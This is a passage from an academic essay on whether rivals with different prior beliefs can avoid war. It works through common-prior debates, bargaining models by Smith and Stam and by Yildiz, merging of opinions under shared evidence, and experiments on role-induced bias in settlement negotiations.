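The true state is 1. A cannot tell it from 2, and B cannot tell it from 3. Both governments know that the state is not 4. The model includes 4 only because A thinks the state might be 2, in which case B could not rule out 4. Lipman (2003) calls such extra states "fictitious constructs" that clarify the actual one.

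Aumann's defence is that A and B would agree if they had the same information. But B knows only that the state is 1 or 3, so it knows that the missile works but not whether A knows this. A could not have the same information, because it would then be unsure whether it knew that its own missile worked.

Dekel and Gul accept that a prior makes sense where an earlier stage really existed, as when oil companies assess a field before each takes a secret sample. Two rivals may be in a similar position just before one of them begins secret weapons trials. Even then, their priors may have differed, because a real earlier stage guarantees only that each side had one.

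Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information*, answered that theorists can define a common prior using only people's current beliefs, without any earlier stage. In finite models, two sides' beliefs are consistent with a common prior if and only if there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both expect to profit. If it is common knowledge that A gives itself a 90% chance of winning the war and B gives A only 10%, each would expect to gain 0.8 from a bet of 1 at even odds, so they have no common prior.

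This keeps the assumption meaningful but weakens the case for it. A war that no deal can prevent resembles a bet of this kind, with an added loss for both players. If "sharing a prior" just means being unwilling to make such bets, it cannot also explain why rational rivals would refuse them. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, suggests another interpretation, in which the players believe that they all reason symmetrically from the same information. But two military staffs trained in opposite doctrines have good evidence that they do not reason symmetrically.

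It would also be hard to show from the record of a crisis that two governments had different priors. *Approximately Common Priors* (Lipman 1995) considers models in which priors differ but neither side rules out anything that the other thinks possible. For any such model, there is another with a common prior that matches it for any chosen finite number of layers of belief about belief. Even if a historian discovered what each government thought of the odds, what it thought its rival thought, and so on through ten layers, a shared prior with enough private information would still fit those beliefs, though the private information might have to be very contrived.

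In a survey of economists' arguments for assuming a shared prior, Stephen Morris (1995) returns to Aumann's question of why economists treat utilities as personal and probabilities as shared, and is not persuaded that rationality requires a shared prior. He grants that the assumption helps economists isolate the effects of information, but points out that not every question in economics is about information. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in rejecting the common worry that "anything can happen" in a model once priors may differ. For instance, the priors and costs in the missile example together determined when a deal was possible.

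### How many answers the evidence allows

Philosophers have a parallel debate between uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any claim, and permissivism, the view that it sometimes justifies several. Harsanyi's doctrine is close to uniqueness applied to probabilities.

The philosopher Gideon Rosen supports permissivism by noting that when a jury divides over a hard case, we don't automatically conclude that someone on it is being unreasonable. Roger White defends uniqueness with a thought experiment. If the evidence permits a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she might as well take a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. That would be an absurd way to reach a verdict, so White concludes that the evidence does not permit both.

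Miriam Schoenfield replies that people assess evidence by different standards, for instance in how much weight they give to simplicity. A juror thinks her own standards are more likely than a random pill to lead her to the truth, so she has a reason to refuse the pill. But Hanson's argument casts doubt on this confidence. If she thinks she acquired her standards by luck, and that the juror beside her was at least as likely to acquire good ones, it is hard to see why she should favour her own.

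Defenders of uniqueness face a different difficulty, because they must say what the one rational prior is. A traditional answer is the principle of indifference, on which all possibilities count as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. But the resulting prior depends on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose A's invasion fleet must cross 100 km of water, and A will win if it arrives within four hours. Both sides know only that the fleet's speed will be between 10 and 50 km/h, so the crossing will take between 2 and 10 hours. The fleet has a 62.5% chance of arriving in time if all speeds in that range are equally likely, but only a 25% chance if all crossing times are.

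- A's staff treats all speeds as equally likely. The fleet needs to average more than 25 km/h, so A's chance is 25/40, or 62.5%.
- B's staff treats all crossing times as equally likely. The fleet must take less than 4 hours, so A's chance is 2/8, or 25%, and B's is 75%.

The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 137.5%, so no deal is possible if the war would cost them less than 0.375 of the prize in total. Neither staff has private information or has made an arithmetic error, and both tried to be neutral. Real staffs would know something about engines, weather and past crossings, which would bring their estimates closer together. But they would need to judge which past crossings were relevant, and they could disagree about that for the same reason.

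Even if the same evidence permits more than one reasonable estimate of who would win, the disagreement can rule out a peaceful deal only when the estimates differ by more than the combined costs of fighting. Under a mild permissivism, reasonable estimates of one side's chance of winning might run from 45% to 60%. That 15-point spread leaves plenty of room for a deal if the combined costs are 0.4 of the prize, but it could rule out every deal if they are 0.05.

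Uniqueness would also not guarantee agreement. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual arguments for a shared prior show at most that rational people have the same prior, not that they know this about each other. A government might therefore dismiss a rival's confidence as the product of a strange prior, even though the rival had the same prior and had learned something important.

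### A deal that neither side can find

Rivals who accept Fearon's point that there is only one true probability of victory know that a good deal exists, but they may still fail to agree on one. Suppose A gives itself a 90% chance of winning, B gives A a 10% chance, and war would cost each side 0.2 of the prize's value. A demands at least 0.7 of the prize, but B will concede at most 0.3.

If the true odds are even, the deals that would benefit both sides are those that give A between 0.3 and 0.7, and both sides reject all of them. An even split would leave each side 0.2 better off than war. But A values war at 0.7, so it expects to be 0.2 worse off if it accepts the split, and B expects the same for itself. Both sides can know that a good deal exists without knowing which deal it is, and this knowledge gives neither side a reason to revise its estimate.

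Some followers of Savage would also reject Fearon's premise. They hold that a probability is a degree of belief, and that a war that will happen only once has an outcome but no true probability.

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objects to Fearon's reliance on Harsanyi's doctrine, arguing that equally informed experts routinely disagree. In *The Economic Sins of Modern IR Theory and the Classical Realist Alternative* (2015), he traces the problem to rational expectations theory, an approach in macroeconomics that assumes people make no systematic forecasting errors, as though they all knew the correct model of the economy. He argues that the global financial crisis exposed the theory's limits, and that the theory suits international politics even less.

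Fearon's article already replies to this by treating disagreement between people who have the same facts as a case of bounded rationality. This is consistent, but perhaps no expert in any field meets that standard of rationality. Kirshner's observation cannot refute Harsanyi's doctrine, which concerns how ideal reasoners would think, but it does suggest that a theory of war restricted to such reasoners will leave out a common source of disagreement.

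### Different priors or faulty reasoning

Smith and Stam built a model of war in 2004 in which two nations have different priors about who would eventually win. In their comment on it, Fey and Ramsay accept that the mathematics is consistent but argue that such a model explains very little. In their view, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is the informational counterpart of saying that nations "fight wars because they like to". A theorist who assumes a shared prior has to explain why beliefs diverged before the war and why they later converged, but one who starts with different priors can skip explaining the divergence.

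Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, reply that they set out to explain how rational actors who already disagree might settle their disagreement during a war. This answers part of the charge, because a model can take disagreement as given and still make testable predictions, such as how long a war will last. The reply does not answer Fey and Ramsay's question about where the disagreement came from.

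Fey and Ramsay's position has a similar weakness. Drawing on Aumann's 1998 reply to Gul, they count education, culture and life experience as information. No two governments have ever had the same information in that sense, so a theorist can always attribute a disagreement to some difference in their past, which makes the position very hard to test. Their definition also treats as private information things a government could not disclose if it wanted to, since it can hand over a file but not its officers' thirty years of experience.

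In their 2007 article, Fey and Ramsay relate the two kinds of model mathematically. They call two games strategically equivalent if, once the states are matched up, each player expects the same payoff from every action in both games. Their two propositions concern finite games:

- For any game in which the players share a prior but process information badly, there is an equivalent game in which they process it correctly but have different priors.
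- For any game in which the players process information correctly but have different priors, there is an equivalent game in which they share a prior but process information badly.

To see the idea behind the first proposition, suppose a government gives its missile a 50% chance of working. Its engineers will report a success but say nothing about a failure. A careful government that heard nothing would conclude the missile had failed, but this one overlooks what silence means and stays at 50%. A perfectly rational government would also be at 50% after silence if it had started at 75% and thought the engineers would report a success only two-thirds of the time. After a report of success, both governments would be certain the missile worked, so they would make the same choices whatever they heard.

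For the second proposition, suppose that A and B have no private information, and that A's prior gives the missile a 75% chance of working while B's gives it 25%. Fey and Ramsay make two copies of each state, label one A and the other B, and assign a shared prior over all the copies.

| State | Shared prior |
| --- | --- |
| Missile works, label A | 3/8 |
| Missile fails, label A | 1/8 |
| Missile works, label B | 1/8 |
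| Missile fails, label B | 3/8 |

A now always believes that the label is A, whatever it really is. Given that label, the probability that the missile works is (3/8)/(4/8), or 75%. B always believes that the label is B and arrives at 25%. The two sides disagree again, by as much as they originally did, even though they now have the same prior.

The labels have no military meaning, and A makes the unusual error of ruling out the true state whenever the true label is B. Fey and Ramsay's theorem holds despite some lapses in reasoning, but not this one. So the second proposition does not show that different priors are equivalent to everyday inattention or wishful thinking, because in this example, at least, they correspond to a more serious failure.

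Fey and Ramsay conclude that the choice between divergent priors and flawed reasoning is "largely one of taste". They prefer models of flawed reasoning because these at least offer a mechanism for the disagreement. If the propositions hold, nobody can tell from a government's choices alone whether it has an unusual prior or reasons badly, and whether it counts as rational depends partly on the definition. Outside the model, the two diagnoses can still lead to different expectations. A government that has overlooked what silence means should change its estimate when someone points this out, whereas one that started from a different prior would have no mistake to correct.

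## Models of bargaining and fighting between rivals with different priors

If two governments do start from different priors, how they expect each other's opinions to change matters as well as how much they disagree about who would win. The missile example left this out because the governments either made a deal or fought one decisive war. Real wars consist of many battles, and the sides can negotiate again after any of them.

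### War as a random walk

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam 2004) models war as a random walk, a process in which chance decides the direction of each step. Two rivals, A and B, fight over a row of forts. Each battle is over the next fort and moves the front line by one place. A wins the war if it takes every fort and loses if it has none left. Luck can decide such a war, as in a lottery, but every battle also harms both sides, as in a contest of endurance.

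Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, describes an early version of the model. Each round has these steps:

1. One side proposes a division of the prize. Only one of the two ever makes offers.
2. If the other side accepts, the war is over.
3. If it refuses, they fight a battle, which costs both of them something and moves the front line.
4. Both see the result, update their beliefs about who would eventually win, and begin the next round.

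In Smith and Stam's model, the rivals start with different priors about which of them would win a fight to the finish. Smith and Stam count this difference among the basic causes of war, and it is the assumption Fey and Ramsay objected to.

Slantchev proves, for a similar random walk, that if both sides know A's chance of winning each battle, they settle immediately, wherever the front line is. Fighting therefore needs some cause besides the randomness of battle, such as disagreement about A's chance of winning each one.

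A small example shows how battles can settle the disagreement. Suppose four forts stand in a row and each side holds two. Both sides think that A's chance of winning each battle, p, is 75%, 50% or 25%. A wins the war if it gets two battles ahead before B does. Its chance of winning the war is therefore p²/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is 90% if p is 75% and 50% if p is 50%.

A and B each have a prior that puts 75% on being the stronger side and 25% on the two being equal. Each gives itself a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% chance of winning the war, although it expects to win only 69% of the battles. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and, at any point in the war, fighting on to the finish would cost each side another 20.

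| Battles so far | A's estimate of its own chance | B's estimate of its own chance | Least the two accept in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 80% | 120 |
| A wins the first | 93.4% | 50.5% | 103.9 |
| B wins the second | 77.7% | 77.7% | 115.4 |
| A wins the third | 92.4% | 47.5% | 99.9 |

After the third battle, the two minimum demands just fit inside the prize, and the war can end with A taking about 72.4. A holds three forts, as it did after the first battle, when no deal was possible, but each side has won a battle since then. Such a split is more likely if the sides are evenly matched, so both now take that possibility more seriously. Slantchev reports that beliefs in Smith and Stam's model also converge towards the expectation of a stalemate.

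### What a long war teaches

Smith and Stam's model predicts that a later dispute between the same rivals is less likely to turn violent if their last war was long than if it was short. It also predicts that if they do fight again, the new war is likely to be shorter the longer and costlier the last one was. This fits the way rivals learn from battles in the model, because a short war ends before they have learned much and can leave most of their original disagreement in place.

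These predictions don't show that priors differ, because exhaustion could also keep two countries at peace after a long war, and beliefs can also converge in a model with private information. In Slantchev's own model, B knows A's chance of winning a battle, and A knows only that it is low, medium or high. A learns from the battles and from how B negotiates. Here too the two sides usually settle before either wins outright. To settle, they need to agree on how likely each outcome is, but not on who would win.

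Models with private information differ from models with different priors in what A can learn when B rejects an offer. If B has private information, an unreasonable demand from B is a sign of strength, and in Slantchev's model A can learn more from such signs than from the battlefield. If B has no private information and only started from a different prior, A learns nothing new from its refusal. Evidence that governments revise their estimates after a rival's refusals would therefore support the private-information explanation, but Fearon knew of no clear case.

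Slantchev calls the players in Smith and Stam's model "nonrational" and says this makes the model's results hard to relate to those of other models. If he objects only to the players having different priors, his objection depends on Harsanyi's doctrine.

Learning may also fail to bring the sides' demands closer together. In *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?* (2011), the rivals have private information and can fight and make offers at any moment, instead of taking turns. Each holds to extreme demands for much of the war, hoping the other will give in. Whether a government settles today depends partly on the terms it expects to get later.

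### Why persistent optimism can produce a quick deal

In the forts example, each side compared a deal only with a fight to the finish. A government may instead plan to hold out for a while and then settle on better terms. The economist Muhamet Yildiz, in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003), studied when the hope of better terms prevents agreement.

In his model, two players divide a dollar that loses value each day. Each day, one player is picked at random to propose a division, and the other can accept it or wait for the next day. Bargaining power comes only from making offers, because the proposer can exploit the other player's wish to avoid delay. Each player may rate its own chance of being picked higher than its rival does. These beliefs are common knowledge, so any disagreement comes from different priors rather than private information.

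Suppose two players are bargaining over a dollar that loses 30% of its value overnight and is worthless after tomorrow. Each is certain that it will make tomorrow's offer. Tomorrow's proposer can take everything, since the other player will get nothing by waiting. Each player therefore expects to get the whole dollar tomorrow, which is worth 70 cents today. Together they demand $1.40, which is more than the dollar available, so they make no deal today. This is the usual explanation of how optimism prevents agreement, and it has the same form as the inequality for war.

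Now suppose the bargaining lasts four days and each player is always certain that it will make all the remaining offers. The table works backwards from the last day and gives each amount as a share of what is left of the dollar that day.

| Day | What each player expects if it waits | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Nothing | The proposer takes everything |
| 3 | The whole dollar on day 4, worth 70 cents now | No deal |
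| 2 | The whole dollar on day 4, worth 49 cents now | The proposer gives 49 cents and keeps 51 |
| 1 | 51 cents on day 2, worth 36 cents now | A deal |

The players are as optimistic as before, yet they agree on the first day. Both know that their optimism would block a deal on day 3. They would therefore lose a lot by waiting on day 2, so the proposer has to offer almost half. Being the proposer on day 2 is then worth little, so neither player has much reason to wait for it.

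Yildiz's immediate agreement theorem generalizes this. Let δ be the value today of a dollar tomorrow, and S the total that the two players together expect to receive if they wait. S is at least 1 because the players are optimists. The argument starts from a day on which they would agree.

1. They agree today because δS is no more than 1. The proposer gains what is left over, 1 − δS, which is at most 1 − δ.
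2. If each player is certain that it will be the proposer, their hopes count this gain twice. Together they expect at most 1 + (1 − δ), or 2 − δ.
3. A day earlier, that total is worth δ(2 − δ), which equals 1 − (1 − δ)². This is less than 1, so they would also agree a day earlier.

The same argument applies to each earlier day, back to the first. A long run of disagreement is impossible because the dollar would lose too much value in that time. Two players who will remain optimistic for long enough therefore agree immediately, however optimistic they are.

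The theorem assumes that the players do not change their minds about future offers as they bargain, and it applies only to two parties. Ali (2006) shows that persistent optimism can cause delay when more than two are bargaining, which may matter for wars between coalitions. A nearby deadline can cause delay even with two. According to the review *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010), players who wait for the deadline may lose about half of what they are dividing.

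The greatest limit on applying the theorem to war is that its players are optimistic about their shares of a future agreement. Such optimism is partly self-defeating because an agreement needs the consent of an equally optimistic rival, whereas a war to the finish does not. Yildiz acknowledges the problem in an example where each player is certain that it will soon have an option worth more than half the dollar that it can take without the other's permission. If the discounted values of these outside options add up to more than a dollar, the players never agree, however long the bargaining lasts. Rivals who each value war at 70 out of 100 are in this position. The theorem is more relevant to governments that expect a stronger bargaining position, for instance because they think a powerful mediator will take their side.

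### Waiting for events to persuade the rival

*Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) lets the players revise their beliefs about who will make future offers as they watch who makes the current ones. A player who believes it has the stronger position must also believe that its rival will probably come to see this and then accept worse terms. If the rival is likely to learn quickly, waiting can be better than settling immediately.

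For example, suppose A begins as if it had watched ten rounds and made the offer in eight of them, while B begins as if A had made the offer in two of ten. A therefore gives itself an 80% chance of making the offer in any future round, and B gives A 20%. After ten real rounds, each side updates its estimate by adding the number of offers A actually made to its starting count of eight or two, then dividing by 20.

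- A expects to have made eight of the ten offers. B would then put A's chance at (2 + 8)/20, or 50%, while A would still be at 80%.
- B expects A to have made only two. A would then have come down to (8 + 2)/20, or 50%, while B would still be at 20%.

Each player expects that, on average, its own estimate will not change over ten rounds and its rival's will move halfway toward it. The two players cannot both be right, but the gap between their estimates will shrink from 60 percentage points to 30 whatever happens in those rounds.

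Suppose each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1%. Yildiz's formulas then imply that the players settle after 10 to 13 rounds, having lost 10% to 12% of the prize. They still disagree by 26 to 30 points when they settle. If they waited until the gap was too small to block a deal in any version of the game, they would wait for 584 rounds. They settle much earlier because new evidence changes an experienced player's beliefs less. Once another round would close the gap by no more than about one point, neither player has enough to gain from persuading the other.

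In this model, optimists with firm beliefs make peace faster than optimists whose beliefs change easily. If A had started as though it had already seen itself make 800 offers in 1,000 rounds, and B as though it had seen A make 200, the initial gap would again be 60 points. But one more round would hardly change either side's beliefs, so they would agree immediately.

The waiting is wasteful even given the players' own beliefs. They know from the start exactly when they will settle, and both know that some immediate deal would leave each better off. They disagree about which deal that is, because each expects the coming rounds to favour it. According to the review, players may lose about 17% of the prize in this way.

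Yildiz suggests the Israeli-Palestinian conflict as an application, with the United States as the mediator. The two sides may share all their information about the mediator and still disagree about whose position it will favour. Both learn something from a proposal like the American one of December 2000, and each may hope that its opponent will learn more from the next.

The model fits a shooting war less closely. Its players learn simply by waiting, and delay shrinks the prize by the same proportion for both. Governments at war have to fight to learn, and a side that fights to persuade its rival may collapse before it succeeds. The hope of persuading a rival can still prolong a war. A general who is confident of winning the next battle may refuse a deal that is better for him than fighting to the finish, because he expects a better one after the battle. The deal that became possible after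 three battles in the example with the forts might therefore come too early for either side to accept.

Both of Yildiz's results also assume that each player knows what the other believes. In the first model, a player does better if its rival knows that it is optimistic, so if beliefs were hidden, each player would have a reason to exaggerate its optimism. Rivals with different priors and no military secrets could then have private information about how confident they are.

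### Whether shared evidence removes different priors

The delay in *Waiting to Persuade* depends on evidence bringing the players' beliefs closer together, as Savage expected it to do for all reasonable priors. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved more generally in 1962 that if two people agree about which events are impossible, their predictions of future observations converge as they watch the same sequence of observations. Statisticians call this the merging of opinions. It is often used to defend the common prior assumption, on the grounds that people who have lived in the same world for long enough should have lost their initial differences.

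In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) accept the theorem but point out a gap in this defence. People who are unsure how to interpret the evidence can agree about what they will observe next and still disagree about what explains it.

One of their cases is easy to adapt to the missile example. A again starts with a 50% estimate of the chance that the missile can get through B's defences, and B starts with 10%. Both now read a long series of intelligence reports. They agree that there is a 75% chance that the reports are sound, in which case 70% of them point to the truth, and a 25% chance that they are misleading, in which case only 30% do.

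After thousands of reports, 70% say that the missile can get through. This figure fits exactly if the missile can get through and the reports are sound, or if it cannot and the reports are misleading. Both sides initially thought the reports were three times as likely to be sound as misleading, so each multiplies its odds that the missile can get through by three. A ends up 75% confident that it can, and B 25%.

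In the earlier example, a single success in a foreign war left the two governments at the same figures, too far apart for a deal, but more successes would have closed the gap. Here, more reports would not close it, because they are equally likely under both explanations. The governments still have no deal, even though they agree, as Blackwell and Dubins proved they must, that 70% of future reports will say that the missile works.

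A doubt of one in four is substantial. If both sides had thought the reports only 1% likely to be misleading, A would have ended at 99% and B at about 92%, which is close enough for a deal. Much smaller doubts can still leave the two sides far apart if they expect slightly different things from sound evidence. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) gives an example.

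Suppose A is almost certain that between 69.5% and 70.5% of the reports will point to the truth, and B is almost certain that between 71.5% and 72.5% will. Each leaves a tiny probability that the reports follow no known pattern and are worthless. If exactly 70% of the reports say that the missile can get through, that is the share A expected, and A becomes nearly certain that the missile can get through. B thought this share almost impossible whether or not the missile can get through, so it concludes that the reports are worthless and still gives the missile a 10% chance of getting through. Before reading any reports, each side was nearly certain that it would learn the truth and that the other would not.

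If both sides had been completely certain of their figures, B would have attributed the missing two points to chance and agreed with A, however many reports there were. Yet the longer a shortfall persists, the less plausible it is that chance explains it. Acemoglu and colleagues think it more reasonable for people to question their assumptions eventually. For example, someone who found traces of nuclear material at three sites would suspect a secret weapons programme, but would suspect a faulty detector if every building in the country showed traces.

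They also mention the dispute over whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, in which experts disagreed despite having the same data. People who believed Iraq had the weapons presumably dismissed contrary reports from inspectors and journalists as biased. The case illustrates the mechanism, but it does not show that the experts reasoned correctly from different priors, since wishful thinking could produce the same pattern.

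In the 2016 paper, whether slight doubt prevents agreement depends on how quickly probability falls as the evidence departs from what a person expects. Agreement survives a small amount of doubt if probability falls very quickly, as in the normal distribution, but a large disagreement can persist if it falls more slowly, as in the Pareto distribution. The difference comes from how people treat events they consider extremely unlikely, where they have little experience to guide them. The paper also shows that when doubt is small enough, beliefs can stay close together for a long time before they diverge. A war with a few dozen battles may end before that happens.

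Fighting could also resolve a disagreement that no amount of peacetime evidence, such as intelligence reports, would settle, much as Blainey thought. In Smith and Stam's model, the two sides disagree about how often A will win battles, and battles are direct evidence of this. To settle the dispute, the sides need only agree about future observations, which the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins guarantees. The argument holds only while later battles resemble earlier ones. If a new weapon or ally arrives, each side has to interpret what the old results imply.

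Governments could still have different priors after centuries of shared history. Yildiz explains this in *Waiting to Persuade* with a result by the statistician David Freedman. When observations can take infinitely many values, the cases in which two people's opinions merge are, in a precise mathematical sense, exceptional. Yildiz suggests that general experience of life offers this infinite range of observations, while a single negotiation offers a much narrower one. Two governments could therefore bring lasting differences to a dispute and still learn to agree about the issue they are negotiating.

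### Deals that depend on a later event

Rivals may not need to agree on the odds, because they can make a deal that gives more to whoever turns out to be right. The rivals in the earlier example each give themselves a 90% chance of winning a war. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would inflict losses of 20 on each side, war is worth 70 to each, and no fixed division satisfies both. But if each side also gave itself a 90% chance of winning a harmless public contest, they could sign a contingent settlement, a peaceful deal whose terms depend on a later event that everyone can observe, such as the result of that contest.

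| Option | Value to A, as A sees it | Value to B, as B sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| War | 70 | 70 |
| Even split | 50 | 50 |
| Contest, winner takes 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Contest, winner takes 80 and loser takes 20 | 74 | 74 |

Both sides prefer either contest to war. The winner-take-all contest offers each the same gamble as war without the cost of 20. The values add up to far more than the prize because each side thinks that the other is making a bad bet. Yildiz proves a related result for bargaining in general: if the parties can write every deal that would be efficient given their beliefs, there is always an equilibrium in which they agree immediately, however optimistic they are. Different priors alone therefore do not make war unavoidable. They do so only when something also rules out this kind of deal. (Some proposals for AI systems that serve parties with different beliefs use similar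 bets to divide control.)

Litigants sometimes sign high-low contracts, in which they go to trial but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a large fixed sum after losing and a small one after winning. The review cites work by Prescott, Spier and Yoon, who show that this can be the best choice for two optimists who dislike risk, because it lets each bet on the verdict while protecting both from an extreme award. But the litigants still pay for the trial, whereas two governments want to avoid war altogether. Governments also have no court to enforce such a contract.

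One obstacle is finding a contest that both sides accept as a stand-in for war. A may be confident because of its soldiers' morale and B because of its mountains, and no single exercise tests both.

The missile is an easier case, because A and B agree that the war would depend on whether it can get through. Suppose A puts that chance at 75% and B at 25%, so that war is worth 52.5 to each. They could test the missile publicly against a copy of B's defences. If it got through, both would give A a 95% chance of winning the war, and any deal that gave A at least 75 would suit both. If it failed, both would give A a 5% chance, and any deal that gave A at most 25 would suit both. Before the trial, each side expects to get 68.75 if they will settle in the middle of whichever range applies.

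Even so, B might not want to show A how its defences work. Either side might also explain away a bad result by claiming that the copy was inaccurate or that someone had tampered with the missile. The same doubt about how to read evidence can keep opinions from merging.

The other obstacle is that the loser may refuse to hand over the prize. Two governments could find a football match in which each gave its own team a 90% chance, but losing it would not change a government's opinion of its army. The loser would still value war at 70 and would fight rather than give up the prize. In the winner-take-all contest, the loser will hand over the prize only if the result has cut its estimate of its chances in a war to 20% or less. If the loser keeps 20, an estimate of 40% or less is enough. The winner has no reason to break that deal, since it gets 80, and even certain victory in a war would bring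 it only 100 − 20 = 80.

The terms set by a contest that reveals who would win a war are therefore largely self-enforcing. They can still fail if the prize is a source of military strength. The loser may expect that if it hands over a mountain pass, the winner will come back for more, so it may prefer to fight while it still holds the pass.

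## Experiments on people given the same information

Experimenters can rule out private information as the cause of a disagreement by giving both sides the same documents and telling them so, whereas historians can seldom rule it out when two governments disagree before a war.

### One case file and two predictions

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students read the same 27 pages of material from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. If they failed to settle, the award would be the amount a Texas judge had chosen after reading the same pages. The students did not learn until the end that this was $30,560.

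Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes the procedure:

1. Each student privately writes down what settlement would be fair and guesses the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 earns a $1 bonus.
2. The two students negotiate face to face for up to 30 minutes. Every five minutes both submit a bid, and if the bids overlap they settle at the midpoint.
3. If the bids don't overlap, each student pays $5,000 in legal fees and they try again.
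4. If the sixth round fails, the judge's award applies.

Neither student has private information about the case. They also have no reason to exaggerate their guesses, since their opponent never sees them.

Some pairs learned their roles before reading the file. In these pairs, the plaintiff's guess averaged about $18,600 higher than the defendant's, and 28% failed to settle. Other pairs read the file and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. Their gap was about $6,900, which could only be chance because they didn't know their roles when they guessed, and 6% failed to settle.

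The same researchers had previously shown only that pairs with larger gaps settled less often. Random timing rules out the possibility that quarrelsome students both overrate their case and refuse to compromise, without one causing the other.

The students were assigned their roles at random, much as Hanson's imaginary coin toss decides who receives which prior. To justify expecting a higher award only because she was drawn as the plaintiff, a student would have to think the draw was connected to a decision the judge had already made. Random assignment also spreads any real differences in background evenly between the two roles. The average gap between plaintiffs and defendants is therefore a mistake rather than a reasonable difference in priors, although the experiment doesn't show how much each side contributed to it.

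### How a possible deal disappears

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case with 98 MBA students, whose results counted towards their grades. In the 26 pairs that negotiated as before, the average gap was $21,783, and nine pairs (35%) failed to settle. Across the whole experiment, the gap averaged $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not.

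Even the larger gap did not rule out a deal at the start. Going all the way to the judge cost each student $25,000, so a pair could save $50,000 by settling in the first round. As in the model of war, a deal exists as long as the gap is smaller than the costs the two can still avoid. Fees already paid can't be recovered, so the range of possible deals shrinks with every failed round.

| Round | Combined fees the pair can still avoid | Is there a deal if the gap is $21,783? | Is there a deal if the gap is $41,800? |
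| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| 3 | $30,000 | Yes | No |
| 4 | $20,000 | No | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | No | No |
| 6 | $0 | No | No |

This calculation assumes that the students care only about their expected payoff and do not change their predictions. Under these assumptions, optimism alone does not explain the typical failed negotiation. The students must also have held out for a better deal while the savings shrank, as Yildiz's optimists do near a deadline. They may also have rejected profitable deals they thought unfair.

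### Whether people can correct the mistake

In the other 23 pairs, the researchers asked the students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. The average gap fell to $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. Average legal fees per pair fell from $27,308 to $13,478.

The students received no new facts about the accident, so the exercise should have changed little if they had merely started from different priors and already weighed everything in the file. The result suggests that they had neglected some of that evidence. However, the instructions told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than plaintiffs expect, and defendants that awards are often higher than defendants expect. Some students may have moved their estimates because they guessed what the experimenters wanted, as Babcock and colleagues acknowledge.

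Simply telling people about the bias did not help. In earlier work by the same group, students who had heard about it expected it in their opponent but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is an obstacle to the learning that Aumann's theorem describes, because a plaintiff who attributes the defendant's low estimate to bias has no reason to move towards it.

Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students at 12 US law schools and found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the judgment, but not in their views of a fair settlement. Two rivals may therefore still disagree about what each deserves after their forecasts are corrected.

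Psychologists often call such errors motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to be true. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that bargainers remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and that pairs with larger biases had longer strikes in a simulated wage dispute. But a person could also become biased just by spending time building one side's case.

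Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, favours the neutral term "role-induced bias" for this reason. He had 391 law students, in groups of three, argue a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of those who had played a justice. The students had known their roles for as little as 40 minutes. They had also finished arguing, so they had little to gain from believing in their side.

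Spamann also reminded some students that they were now giving their opinion as neutral observers. The gap was 26 percentage points with the reminder and 31 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. He points out that the overall gap of 30 points is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias, since a few people who identify strongly with their role could produce a large average difference.

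*Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) describes earlier experiments in which people also gave biased verdicts on evidence they had all read. In one, participants investigated suspected cheating on behalf of either the university or the student. Their assigned side influenced their conclusions even though the experimenters had told them to be fair. An intelligence service could have the same problem if it assigns analysts to make the case for a war plan and later asks them whether the plan will work.

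### A weaker result in the replication

The effect on settlement is less certain than the effect on predictions. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the difference was much smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis of the old and new data together gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect.

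They still consider the replication successful, partly because self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect they did find. That seems generous, because their results support the proposed mechanism but give little reason to trust the original 22-point difference in failed settlements as an estimate of how large its effect is.

The stakes were also tiny, since $10,000 in the 1995 study's lawsuit was worth $1 to the students (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Practising negotiators may nevertheless have similar biases. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) reviews a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania showed self-serving ideas of fairness, although these negotiators were not randomly assigned to their sides.

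### What people infer from an offer to bet

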